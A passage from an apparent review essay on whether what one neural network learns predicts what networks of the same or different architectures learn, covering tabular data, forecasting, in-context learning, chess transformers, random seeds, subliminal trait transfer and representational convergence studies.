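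This seems to be a real mismatch between an architecture's inductive bias and a kind of data, at least for medium-sized tables. It persisted into 2025, when the survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* reported that many studies still treated boosted trees (a leading tree-based method) as strong baselines.

Some newer systems, such as TabPFN, are pretrained. TabPFN is a transformer whose developers trained it on a very large number of artificial tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input, along with the unlabelled ones, and predicts the missing labels without further training. If a system like this beats trees, much of its advantage is probably due to pretraining, since the transformers that lost in 2022 also used attention. Grinsztajn and colleagues' ranking applies to networks that start from random weights on each table.

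### Time series

Transformers seem well suited to forecasting time series, such as predicting tomorrow's electricity use from past readings, because the data form a sequence. By 2022, several teams had published transformers for long-range forecasting, including Informer, whose paper had won a best-paper award at a major conference. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared five of these models with linear models that compute each future value as a weighted sum of past values.

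The linear models had lower errors than the best transformer on nearly all of nine standard datasets, usually by 20% to 50%. For electricity use 96 hours ahead, the basic linear model had a mean squared error of 0.140, compared with 0.193 for FEDformer, the strongest transformer. The errors were nearly equal on one dataset of equipment temperatures, at 0.375 and 0.376. For exchange rates 96 days ahead, repeating the last known value gave an error of 0.081, compared with 0.148 for FEDformer.

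Zeng and colleagues blame attention, which compares items without regard to their order unless the designer adds information about position. They argue that even then some of the ordering is lost, which matters little in language but a great deal in a series of numbers. As evidence, they report that most of the transformers did not improve, and some got worse, when given a longer history. Their explanation is plausible for these models, but losing order can't be a general defect of transformers, which learn some tasks that depend on it, such as copying a sequence.

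Zeng and colleagues also explain how the earlier successes could have been misleading. The transformers had mostly predicted all the future values at once, while the older methods they beat had predicted one value at a time and fed each prediction back in, so errors accumulated. Zeng and colleagues suspect that most of the transformers' earlier advantage came from predicting all the values at once, which the linear models also did, rather than from attention.

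The datasets were also small, and one, on influenza-like illness, had only 966 weekly readings. Developers have since built time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series from different fields and then applied to new series. As with TabPFN, the main change is in the data and training, and many of these models are still transformers. The 2022 result is therefore good evidence against training a transformer on one short series, but much weaker evidence about a pretrained transformer.

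### What the successes have in common

Most of the successes involved a great deal of data or a simulator that could produce more. The vision transformer needed tens of millions of labelled images to overtake ResNets, and AlphaZero played tens of millions of games. DreamerV3 is a partial exception, since it set records on simulated robots with only 500,000 steps of experience. But it learned more from each step than most programs do, because its world model was trained to reconstruct everything the agent observed. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction signal from shaping the model's internal representations, performance fell much more than when they stopped the reward signal from doing so.

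All the successful systems also had a clear objective and feedback that a program could give automatically, by checking the next pixel, the label of a picture or the winner of a game. These conditions can't be sufficient, because forecasts and tables have them too. A program can easily compare a forecast with what happened, yet the transformers still lost. The tables and time series lacked a large supply of similar data and a structure that suited the networks' biases. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

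These conditions are probably a better guide to success in a new domain than the name of the architecture. A transformer's success with 300 million labelled images is a fairly good reason to expect success on another task with a similar supply of labelled data, but a poor reason to expect it on a hospital's table of 5,000 patients. ResNets also did well with plentiful data, so the transformer's success is only weak evidence for its architecture.

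### Why the published record overstates transfer

Researchers are more likely to write up an application that works than one that doesn't. Suppose ten teams try an architecture in ten new fields and it succeeds in four. If the four successful teams publish and only one of the others does, a reader finds four successes in five attempts. The reader would overestimate how often the architecture transfers, even if every published result were correct.

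Papers can also overstate a model's success. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that most papers introducing a deep network for tables claimed to match or beat trees, but most of these methods seemed to fail on datasets their designers hadn't used. They point to small numbers of test datasets and unequal tuning of the new method and its rivals. The 2025 survey likewise found that the advantages of deep networks sometimes shrank as researchers added more datasets. In time series, the weak baselines had made a line of published models look better than a weighted sum. In both fields, researchers corrected the record by testing other people's models against strong, simple alternatives, so a success that has survived such a test deserves more weight than one reported only by the model's designers.

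But some unreported failures come from how a model was trained, not from its architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mention in an appendix that an early version of their vision transformer, which averaged the patches before classifying the picture, performed very poorly. They first suspected the design, but found that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, explained the whole difference. A team that had stopped at the first result would have counted it as a failure of transformers on images.

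## Does the same architecture learn the same thing when the data or the random start changes?

Researchers can test this by keeping a network's design fixed and changing only its training data or its initial weights. The training data can determine whether a transformer learns an ability at all. Changing the initial weights often has little effect on ordinary test performance, but it can change how the network works internally and how it handles unusual inputs.

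### Learning from examples in the prompt

Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. It became prominent with GPT-3, at about the time transformers were displacing recurrent networks, so the new architecture was an obvious explanation. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by training small transformers on data with different statistics.

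They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. The transformer saw eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could either memorise the labels in its weights or look for the ninth character among the eight examples and copy its label. To find out which it had learned, the team showed it four examples each of two characters that were absent from its training data, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

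The transformers learned from the examples only if their training data had two properties. Many sequences had to be "bursty", which here meant that the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight examples. The data also had to include many different characters. Natural language has both properties, since an unusual surname may be missing from almost every document and then occur ten times in one. Giving each character several possible labels, or using more varied drawings of it, made memorising harder and also strengthened learning from examples.

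In these experiments all the characters were about equally common, and a network that became good at learning from examples became worse at memorising. Language models can do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one network by making the character frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the item ranked x is proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 1 and 12,800 classes (including rotated and mirrored versions), the most common class makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten about 29%, while most classes are rare. The network memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from examples. When α was 0 it did not memorise, and when the distribution was much steeper it stopped learning from examples. Word frequencies in natural languages have an α close to 1.

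The architecture mattered too. Chan and colleagues trained ordinary RNNs and LSTMs on the same data, with the same number of layers and weights as the transformer, and tried many settings. None rose above chance at learning from examples. They were also worse than the transformer at memorising, so a tendency to memorise instead can't explain the failure. The comparison covers only these two older recurrent designs, so it doesn't show what a state-space model such as Mamba would do.

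The differences among the transformers are the bigger problem for inferring one system's abilities from another with the same architecture. Networks with identical designs either had in-context learning or lacked it, depending on how often characters recurred in their data. Someone who had seen the ability in one transformer could not have predicted it in another without knowing the statistics of the second one's data.

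### Chess with and without chess data

Transformers also differ enormously in how well they play chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to play without searching through possible continuations. For each position in 10 million human games from the website Lichess, the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. The transformers learned to predict which of 128 ranges each estimate would fall into. To play, a transformer rates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

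The largest model reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorising can't explain the result. Against other programs, its rating was 2,299, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI, was rated 1,755. On the Elo scale, that 544-point lead implies an expected score of about 96% of the available points. A chess transformer with only 9 million weights was rated 2,054.

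The ratings of more recent chat models vary widely with the test. In August 2025, the news site Chessdom reported an estimated human rating of 1,686 for OpenAI's o3, based on a contest in which the models received only text. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated o3 at about 758 on its low reasoning setting, after games against an engine. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top of one leaderboard in April with 1,869, but another test gave it only about 1,150. Ratings from different groups of opponents aren't strictly comparable, as the chess transformer's own two ratings show. Still, no general model on these lists came close to the 2,299 that Ruoss and colleagues' network scored against other programs, even though that network has far fewer weights than a modern chat model.

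The two systems differed in more than their training data. Ruoss and colleagues gave their network the current position, whereas GPT-3.5 received the list of moves and had to infer the position from it. Stockfish also supplied a value for every legal move, which is much more information than a record of the moves people chose. Data, objective and input format together probably made a difference of hundreds of points between systems from the same broad family.

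Among transformers trained on chess, the details of the data still mattered. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested several against Stockfish at different strengths. Its own chess-trained Llama model had an estimated rating of 2,630, whereas an earlier chess model built on GPT-2 lost every game by repeatedly making illegal moves. A small GPT-style model by Karvonen played at a rating of about 2,000 as White but lost every game as Black, which reduced its overall rating to 1,301. The paper attributes the losses as Black to the model's training games, in which a strong engine always played White.

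A hybrid system can also make a language model seem better at chess than it is. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, which a Princeton team released in October. Queen combines a board-reading network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with a small language model that turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. Queen is rated 2,697 Elo, but without the chess network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The language model had learned to rely on the chess network, so it might have done better if the team had trained it to play alone. Even so, Queen's rating is very poor evidence of how well other language models can play chess.

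### The same design from different random starts

Software usually generates the initial weights and the order of the training data from a number called a seed. Two networks that differ only in their seeds can reach the same loss by learning different rules, just as the two rules for the series 2, 4, 8 both fit those numbers but give different next numbers.

Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on inputs unlike any they trained on, depending on which algorithm training happened to find. Levine's main example is the group tasks that Chughtai and colleagues studied, where the representations a network uses change from one random seed to the next. Nobody can yet predict from the architecture which representations a network will learn, or even how probable each is. Levine lists this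 as an open problem for a network with just one hidden layer.

Tests on familiar inputs can't reveal differences in how two copies of a system handle unusual ones. If a source system handles an unusual case well, a copy trained from a different seed may not, even when the two score the same on a standard benchmark. It is much harder to establish how often this happens in large language models, because training one many times is expensive.

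Tang and colleagues found a trait that depends on the random seed in Pythia models with 160 million weights. They measured how strongly an animal preference passed from a teacher to a student when both came from the same stage of pretraining. The transfer was weak at early stages and rose sharply later, but the timing and size of the rise varied between models of the same design. The teachers had a near-perfect preference even at early stages, so slow learning by the teachers doesn't explain the delay. Someone who compared two models halfway through training could have concluded that only one was susceptible. In contrast, Trott's previous-token heads appeared on almost the same schedule in every Pythia model. Perhaps a simple component develops more regularly than an effect that depends on many parts of the network.

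Studies of random starts also depend on the starts being different. PolyPythia is a public collection of Pythia models that researchers use for such comparisons. Tang and colleagues found that some of its models, which were supposed to differ only in their initial weights, did not have different initialisation seeds. The team had to train two new models for that comparison. Treating the released ones as independent would have exaggerated how well networks from different starts agree.

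### The clock and pizza algorithms

Small networks that learn to add on a clock face offer a closer look at whether training arrives at the same method each time. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. More generally, the task is to find (a + b) mod n, the remainder after dividing a + b by n. In the "clock" account, the network first places each number on a circle:

a → (cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

Here f is a whole number called the frequency. The network then combines the two points into one whose angle is the sum of their angles:

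(cos(2πf(a + b)/n), sin(2πf(a + b)/n))

With n = 12 and f = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, at about (−0.87, 0.5). The rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y gives the new horizontal coordinate as 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The corresponding rule for sines gives the vertical coordinate as about 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. This method requires the network to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention allows it to do.

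A network can score each possible answer c by cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which is highest for the right answer. Trained networks use several values of the frequency f, which helps separate the right answer from the wrong ones. For example, when n = 12 and f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, so they are hard to tell apart. With f = 5, the neighbours score −0.87, but some other wrong answers score 0.87. If the network adds the scores for both frequencies, the right answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.

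In the "pizza" account, the network adds the coordinates instead of multiplying them. For 9 and 5 this gives (−0.87, −0.5), a point at 210 degrees, halfway between 150 and 270. Doubling 210 gives 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The point's distance from the centre now depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If they are on opposite sides of the clock, as 9 and 3 are, the coordinates cancel out and this frequency gives no information about the answer, a weakness the clock method doesn't have.

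Zhong and co-authors claimed in 2023 that both methods occur in practice. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention shares were constant. The two networks were otherwise very similar and learned from the same data, but the first appeared to use the clock method and the second the pizza method. If so, a small change to the design produced a different algorithm, which would be a serious problem for universality.

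Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) replied in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the two networks share one geometry. They downloaded trained networks that Zhong's team had published, grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole. The points should form a circle, with a hole in the middle, if a network uses the clock method, and fill a disc if it uses the pizza method. In both networks, the points formed a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong's team had treated as the distinguishing sign of the pizza method.

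The reply includes a theorem to explain this. It models each neuron's input as cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ), where φ and ψ are learned shifts. Since a + b equals b + a, we might expect the two shifts to follow the same pattern. The theorem shows that the points form a disc if the shifts are always equal, and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) if they are independent. A clock cannot arise under these assumptions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the assumptions almost always held across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

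One design in their study did produce a torus. It placed the representations of the two numbers end to end instead of adding them or passing them through attention. Design can therefore still change the geometry, although the two shapes are related because the disc is a flattened torus. Universality remains unproven, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim only to have removed a counterexample to it. Not everyone has adopted their description, and Levine's September 2026 survey still presents the clock as what a transformer learns. All these networks learned a single artificial task, so they are a poor guide to how a language model does arithmetic.

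### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data, such as a preference for an animal from lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues recount that Cloud and co-authors discovered the effect and found no transfer between models with independent initialisations, so sharing an architecture was apparently not enough.

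Cloud's team also gave a mathematical reason. In simplified form, suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its preference. Let J be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on, and they usually move towards it. If the student had started with different weights, its J would differ and the guarantee would fail.

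Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that the link between an animal and particular numbers is mostly an accident of the weights and has little to do with meaning. They reasoned that adding the same random noise to the teacher and student would create more of these accidental links. When they did this, the transfer of the teacher's animal preference became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. On their account, a student can pick up the preference only if it has the same accidental links as the teacher, so the two must have started from the same weights.

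In October 2026, Tang and colleagues showed that this last conclusion was too strong. In the comparison described earlier, they found statistically significant transfer whether the models differed in initialisation, data order, training corpus, size or family. They counted the students that beat every control and compared that count with what chance would produce. Among Pythia pairs that differed in both initialisation and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance alone would rarely produce more than 586.

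None of these properties has to match for transfer to occur, but transfer in Pythia was still far stronger when the two models shared pretrained weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general ability to predict text. An effect detectable across thousands of runs may be too small to matter in any one of them.

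In a second set of experiments, the starting point appears to matter much less. The student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including some between models from different families. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up the preference more strongly from a different model than from a teacher built on its own base model.

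However, this method gives the student far more direct information, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear". The researchers tested a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left out animal names. Almost nothing then passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one, but a little still passed between copies of the same model. So the hidden part of the effect seems to depend heavily on shared weights, though some words related to the animals may have remained.

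### Do trained weights share a common subspace?

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much bolder claim that networks with the same architecture end up with weights that vary along only a few common directions, largely regardless of their initialisation, task or data. If they are right, we could infer a great deal about a network's weights from its architecture before training it.

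Their method takes the same layer from many trained networks, subtracts the average and finds the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. They can then rebuild each network from the average and a few of these shared directions, and check whether it still works. They analysed more than 1,200 models. For about 500 vision transformers, they kept 16 directions, and accuracy on familiar tasks fell only from 94.4% to 94.1%. For five models they hadn't used to find the directions, it fell from 91.3% to 87.8%.

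The main limit is that many of the models began from the same pretrained weights. One collection is 500 LoRAs, small sets of adjustments that fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model, all for the language model Mistral-7B. Another is 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3. The team took the 500 vision transformers from a public website without filtering them, so some may well share pretrained weights too. One might expect models that start from the same weights and train briefly to move in similar directions, even if independently trained networks with the same architecture would not. The paper's theory fits this case best, because it assumes that all the models stay close to shared pretrained weights in order to link their weights to what they compute. The paper says that the theory does not prove universality.

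Networks trained from scratch are a better test, but there were far fewer of them. Nine ResNet-50 image classifiers were each trained independently on a different dataset, and rebuilding them from shared directions reduced their average accuracy from 81.00% to 77.91%. The method also worked fairly well on 20 image generators when the researchers found the directions from 19 and rebuilt the remaining one. These results suggest that shared pretrained weights aren't the whole explanation. However, the paper's own measure of whether a collection is suitable for the analysis was low in both cases, which is mainly a reason to test many more networks.

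Kaushik and colleagues suggest that their findings may point to the "relative primacy of model architecture" in shaping the weights. Their experiments can't establish that, because the researchers had no way to compare the directions found in different architectures. Gradient descent may favour a few directions in almost any network, and training on natural images may lead most image classifiers to learn similar filters. Even networks whose weights overlap heavily could have different abilities, because the coefficients along the shared directions still depend on what each network learned.

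## Do different architectures learn the same thing from the same data?

In several experiments, researchers trained different architectures on the same data and found that changing the architecture made much less difference than changing the data. The architecture still limits some abilities, such as copying long sequences exactly, and affects how much computation a network needs.

### Betker's claim about images

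In a June 2023 post, written after almost a year at OpenAI, Betker claimed that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. He based this on watching training runs, which he said looked strikingly similar whatever settings he chose. He thought the models learned their datasets in such detail that they picked up even incidental patterns, such as which photos people tend to take. His main evidence was that large image generators produced the same images whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. He concluded that names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" refer to datasets rather than weights. The post gives no measurements, so readers can't check from it which models he compared or how closely their images matched.

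A few months later, *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) tested nearly the same claim. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The researchers compared seven such models, some built on U-Nets (a convolutional design) and some on transformers. Given the same starting noise, the models produced very similar pictures, even when they also differed in training procedure or in how they removed the noise.

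This is a stronger result than two models producing pictures of equal quality, and the training objective explains part of it. A diffusion model learns to recover a clean picture from a noisy one. If it is trained to minimise squared error, the best possible answer is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability, and that average depends on the data rather than the network.

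But a network that did this perfectly for its training set could only reproduce its training pictures. Any network that makes new pictures must depart from the perfect solution, and these networks evidently do so in nearly the same way. The data alone can't explain that, so the designs probably share an inductive bias. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* draws the same conclusion, and also reports that convolutional networks and transformers classify images about equally well when researchers match their data, computation and training methods. Betker seems to have been right that the choice between these designs matters little, but his "nothing else" goes too far if the designs share a bias that other learners might lack.

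### Llama and Mamba on the same text

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on language models. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. Some came from public collections, and the team trained others from scratch, including Llama-3 transformers with 417 million weights and Mamba state-space models with about 420 million. They trained both designs on three text collections: FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of The Pile without copyrighted material.

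For each checkpoint they measured the loss on unseen text from five collections, and on standard tests of knowledge and common sense. On the tests, the loss shows how improbable the model found the correct answer. They then plotted one loss against another and found that the points followed a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are the same network's losses on two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that networks trained on the given data can reach on those datasets, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. With the invented values K = 2, κ = 1, E_x = 2.5 and E_y = 3, a network with a loss of 3.0 on the first dataset has a loss of 4.0 on the second. If further training lowers the first loss to 2.75, the second falls to 3.5.

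Each way of training a network gives a curve, and the network moves along it as it improves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one factor at a time to see whether the curve moved. Changing the training data moved it a long way, and even removing duplicates from The Pile moved it slightly. Replacing the transformer with Mamba hardly moved it, and changing the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, had a minor effect. Network size, the length of text the network read at once and the optimiser settings made almost no difference.

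The table compares the larger models after about 8 billion tokens of training. MMLU is a test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Training data | Architecture | Mean loss on unseen text | Mean loss on tests | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
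| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu had a mean test loss of 4.04. The Mamba trained on the same data would have been a good guide to that figure, with a loss of 3.88. Although the Llama trained on C4 has exactly the same architecture, its loss of 4.78 would have been a poor guide.

Some gaps are larger than the averages suggest. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Mamba had a loss of 5.27 and Llama 5.73 when both were trained on FineWeb-Edu.

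The curves also don't show how much computation training takes. If one design needs ten times as much computation as another to reach a given loss, both can lie on the same curve, but the more efficient one will get much further along it with the same amount of computation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose data for performance and architecture for efficiency. Efficiency may matter a great deal to a forecaster predicting what a system will be able to do next year on a given budget.

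The models were small by current standards, and a low loss doesn't guarantee skill at a task. Mamba followed the power law on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but never answered them better than chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also studied only conventional training. They mention work by Saunshi and co-authors in which gradually adding layers during training changed how loss related to accuracy on tests. Mayilvahanan's team calls it an open question whether the matching curves reflect similar representations.

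### Features and circuits in Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the internals of Pythia-160M, a transformer, with those of a Mamba model with 130 million weights. Both models were trained on The Pile and split text into the same tokens.

The researchers compared the two networks using sparse autoencoders rather than individual neurons, because Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's neurons and the correlations between the networks' units were almost zero. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, in this case 24,576 per layer. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a punctuation mark or a theme. For each Pythia feature, the researchers found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens.

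The correlation between Pythia and Mamba averaged 0.74. It averaged 0.76 when the researchers matched Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 when they matched two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. Most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba therefore came from the measuring method and the random seed. Changing the architecture as well lowered the average by only 0.02.

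This weakens the argument from a shared architecture. Someone who finds a feature in one Pythia model has good reason to expect something similar in another Pythia model trained on the same text, but almost as good a reason to expect it in Mamba, which has a different architecture.

The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, which any model of English text could be expected to need. For more complex features, most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.8, though the matched features often seemed to share a theme. Wang and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders capture only some of a network's features and that the ones they miss may differ more between designs.

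They then compared the induction circuit, a mechanism that completes repeated patterns. After text containing "Harlow Street", for example, a second "Harlow" makes "Street" more likely. In a transformer, one attention head records at "Street" that the previous token was "Harlow". When "Harlow" appears again, a second head finds the position with that record and copies the token from that position.

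Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from an altered text and watched how the prediction changed. The 17th of its 24 layers mattered most. In that layer, a convolution that mixes nearby tokens combines "Harlow" and "Street" and writes the pair into the network's running summary. When "Harlow" appears again, the network retrieves "Street" from the summary.

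Wang and colleagues conclude that the two networks use the same algorithm, except that Mamba stores the pair one position late, at the token after "Street". Nothing in Mamba's design seems to require this delay, and they could not explain it. They compared the circuits by inspection, without a numerical measure of similarity. Their result fits weak universality fairly well, but Mamba does not contain the exact parts found in transformers.

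### What 162 vision models share

The evidence from vision covers many more designs. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They took most of the models from Conwell and co-authors' 2024 comparison of vision models with brains. They cite it as one of several studies in which training data and objectives often affected the match with brains or behaviour more than architecture did.

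Mahner and colleagues showed each network 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and recorded the activity in its second-to-last layer. For each network, they calculated how similar the activity was for every pair of photographs, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. A dimension might give high values to animals or to red things. To score a dimension's universality, they paired it with its counterpart in each of the other networks and averaged the agreement. They subtracted the agreement that shuffled photographs would produce, so a score near 0 means the agreement is about what chance would produce, and a score of 1 would mean the dimension recurs perfectly in every network.

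Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single network typically agreed at only 0.84, so the highest scores are much closer to perfect than they look. Human raters could usually tell what the most universal dimensions represented, mostly kinds of object, but found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones. The universal dimensions were also better than the others at predicting recordings from the visual cortex of macaques and people's judgments of which objects are alike.

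The team tested the effect of architecture by comparing 64 networks that had all learned the same classification task from the same images. They found no statistically significant difference in universality between architectures, but the estimate was imprecise. The confidence interval for the share of variation explained by architecture ran from 0 to 29%.

The training objective had a clear effect in one comparison. Among networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise objects and scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. Data had less effect than Betker's claim might suggest. Seven networks trained on different large collections of web images scored very similarly, although a network trained only on faces scored about half as high as similar networks trained on varied objects.

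These results suggest that much of what the networks share comes from the visual world, which any large and varied set of photographs will reflect. Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) supports this reading with human brain scans. Networks with very different designs and tasks shared a set of dimensions, and fewer than ten of a network's most universal dimensions accounted for most of its resemblance to the brain.

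Much of what a network learns is not shared with other networks. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions peculiar to one model contributed as much to its overall pattern of similarities as the universal ones did. Networks can also have similar representations and still give different answers. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested a proposal that networks trained to resist adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to fool them) all learn nearly the same thing, whatever their architecture. On the standard ImageNet images, the internal representations became more alike as resistance increased, but the networks gave the same answer less often. Retraining only the final layer brought their answers closer together, so the disagreement seems to have arisen mainly there.

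### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and co-authors proposed a broader hypothesis, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. If this is true, the source and target could differ in both architecture and data and still represent the world in similar ways.

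Their main measure used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they picked out the ten pictures a vision model treated as most similar and the ten captions a language model treated as most similar. If three of the ten pictures belonged to captions on the other list, the score was 0.3. More capable language models tended to agree better with vision models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some other measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when the networks share nothing. One reason is that wider networks look more alike by chance. If two unrelated representations describe each of n inputs with d₁ and d₂ numbers respectively, a standard measure of their overlap has an expected value of d₁d₂/(n − 1), not zero, under simple assumptions. Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every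 layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculating the score many times. They kept only the excess over a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed:

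corrected score = (raw score − τ)/(1 − τ)

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, and anything below the threshold becomes 0. The correction removed most of the trend in measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), the best known of these measures, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. The team proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

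Even that may be an overstatement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that among 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree because no closer items are available. When the researchers searched among 15 million items instead, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still about 800 times chance, but it means that the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. With so many items, a vision model may match a car with others photographed from the same angle, whereas a language model may match it with captions about the same make. Agreement between two vision models held steady when the researchers enlarged the search in the same way. They also found that the gain in agreement from stronger language models levels off for recent ones.

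The vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA in that comparison are both transformers, but they learned from different kinds of data, and their representations matched only on broad categories. This is further evidence that sharing a broad architecture family does little by itself to make representations alike.

Architecture can still make models similar without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* measured CKA between language models and found that it was higher before training (0.864) than after (0.612). The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must have come from their design, their inputs or the measure itself. The paper concludes that part of the similarity between trained models also comes from shared architecture. Mahner and colleagues' untrained vision networks, however, scored close to zero. This is probably because the score measures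 resemblance to trained networks, so untrained networks could resemble one another and still score low. Two transformers that process their inputs alike before training need not acquire the same skills, and *Convergence Without Understanding* found that agreement in representations did not extend to reasoning.

Other critics have questioned what the measurements mean. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that neighbour-based and whole-pattern measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that two representations can count as alike by many criteria, and that the training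 procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained networks reliably meet.

Measurements can also understate what networks share. Networks often spread several features over the same neurons, and *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that this lowers some similarity scores. Suppose one network gives each feature its own neuron and another mixes three features equally in each neuron. The best match between neurons then has a correlation of 1/√3, about 0.58, although both networks contain the same features. Longon and colleagues found that agreement usually rose after they separated the features, both in small artificial networks and in image classifiers. The low scores in some comparisons of neurons are therefore poor evidence that the networks learned different things.

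### Copying, recall and distant parts of an image

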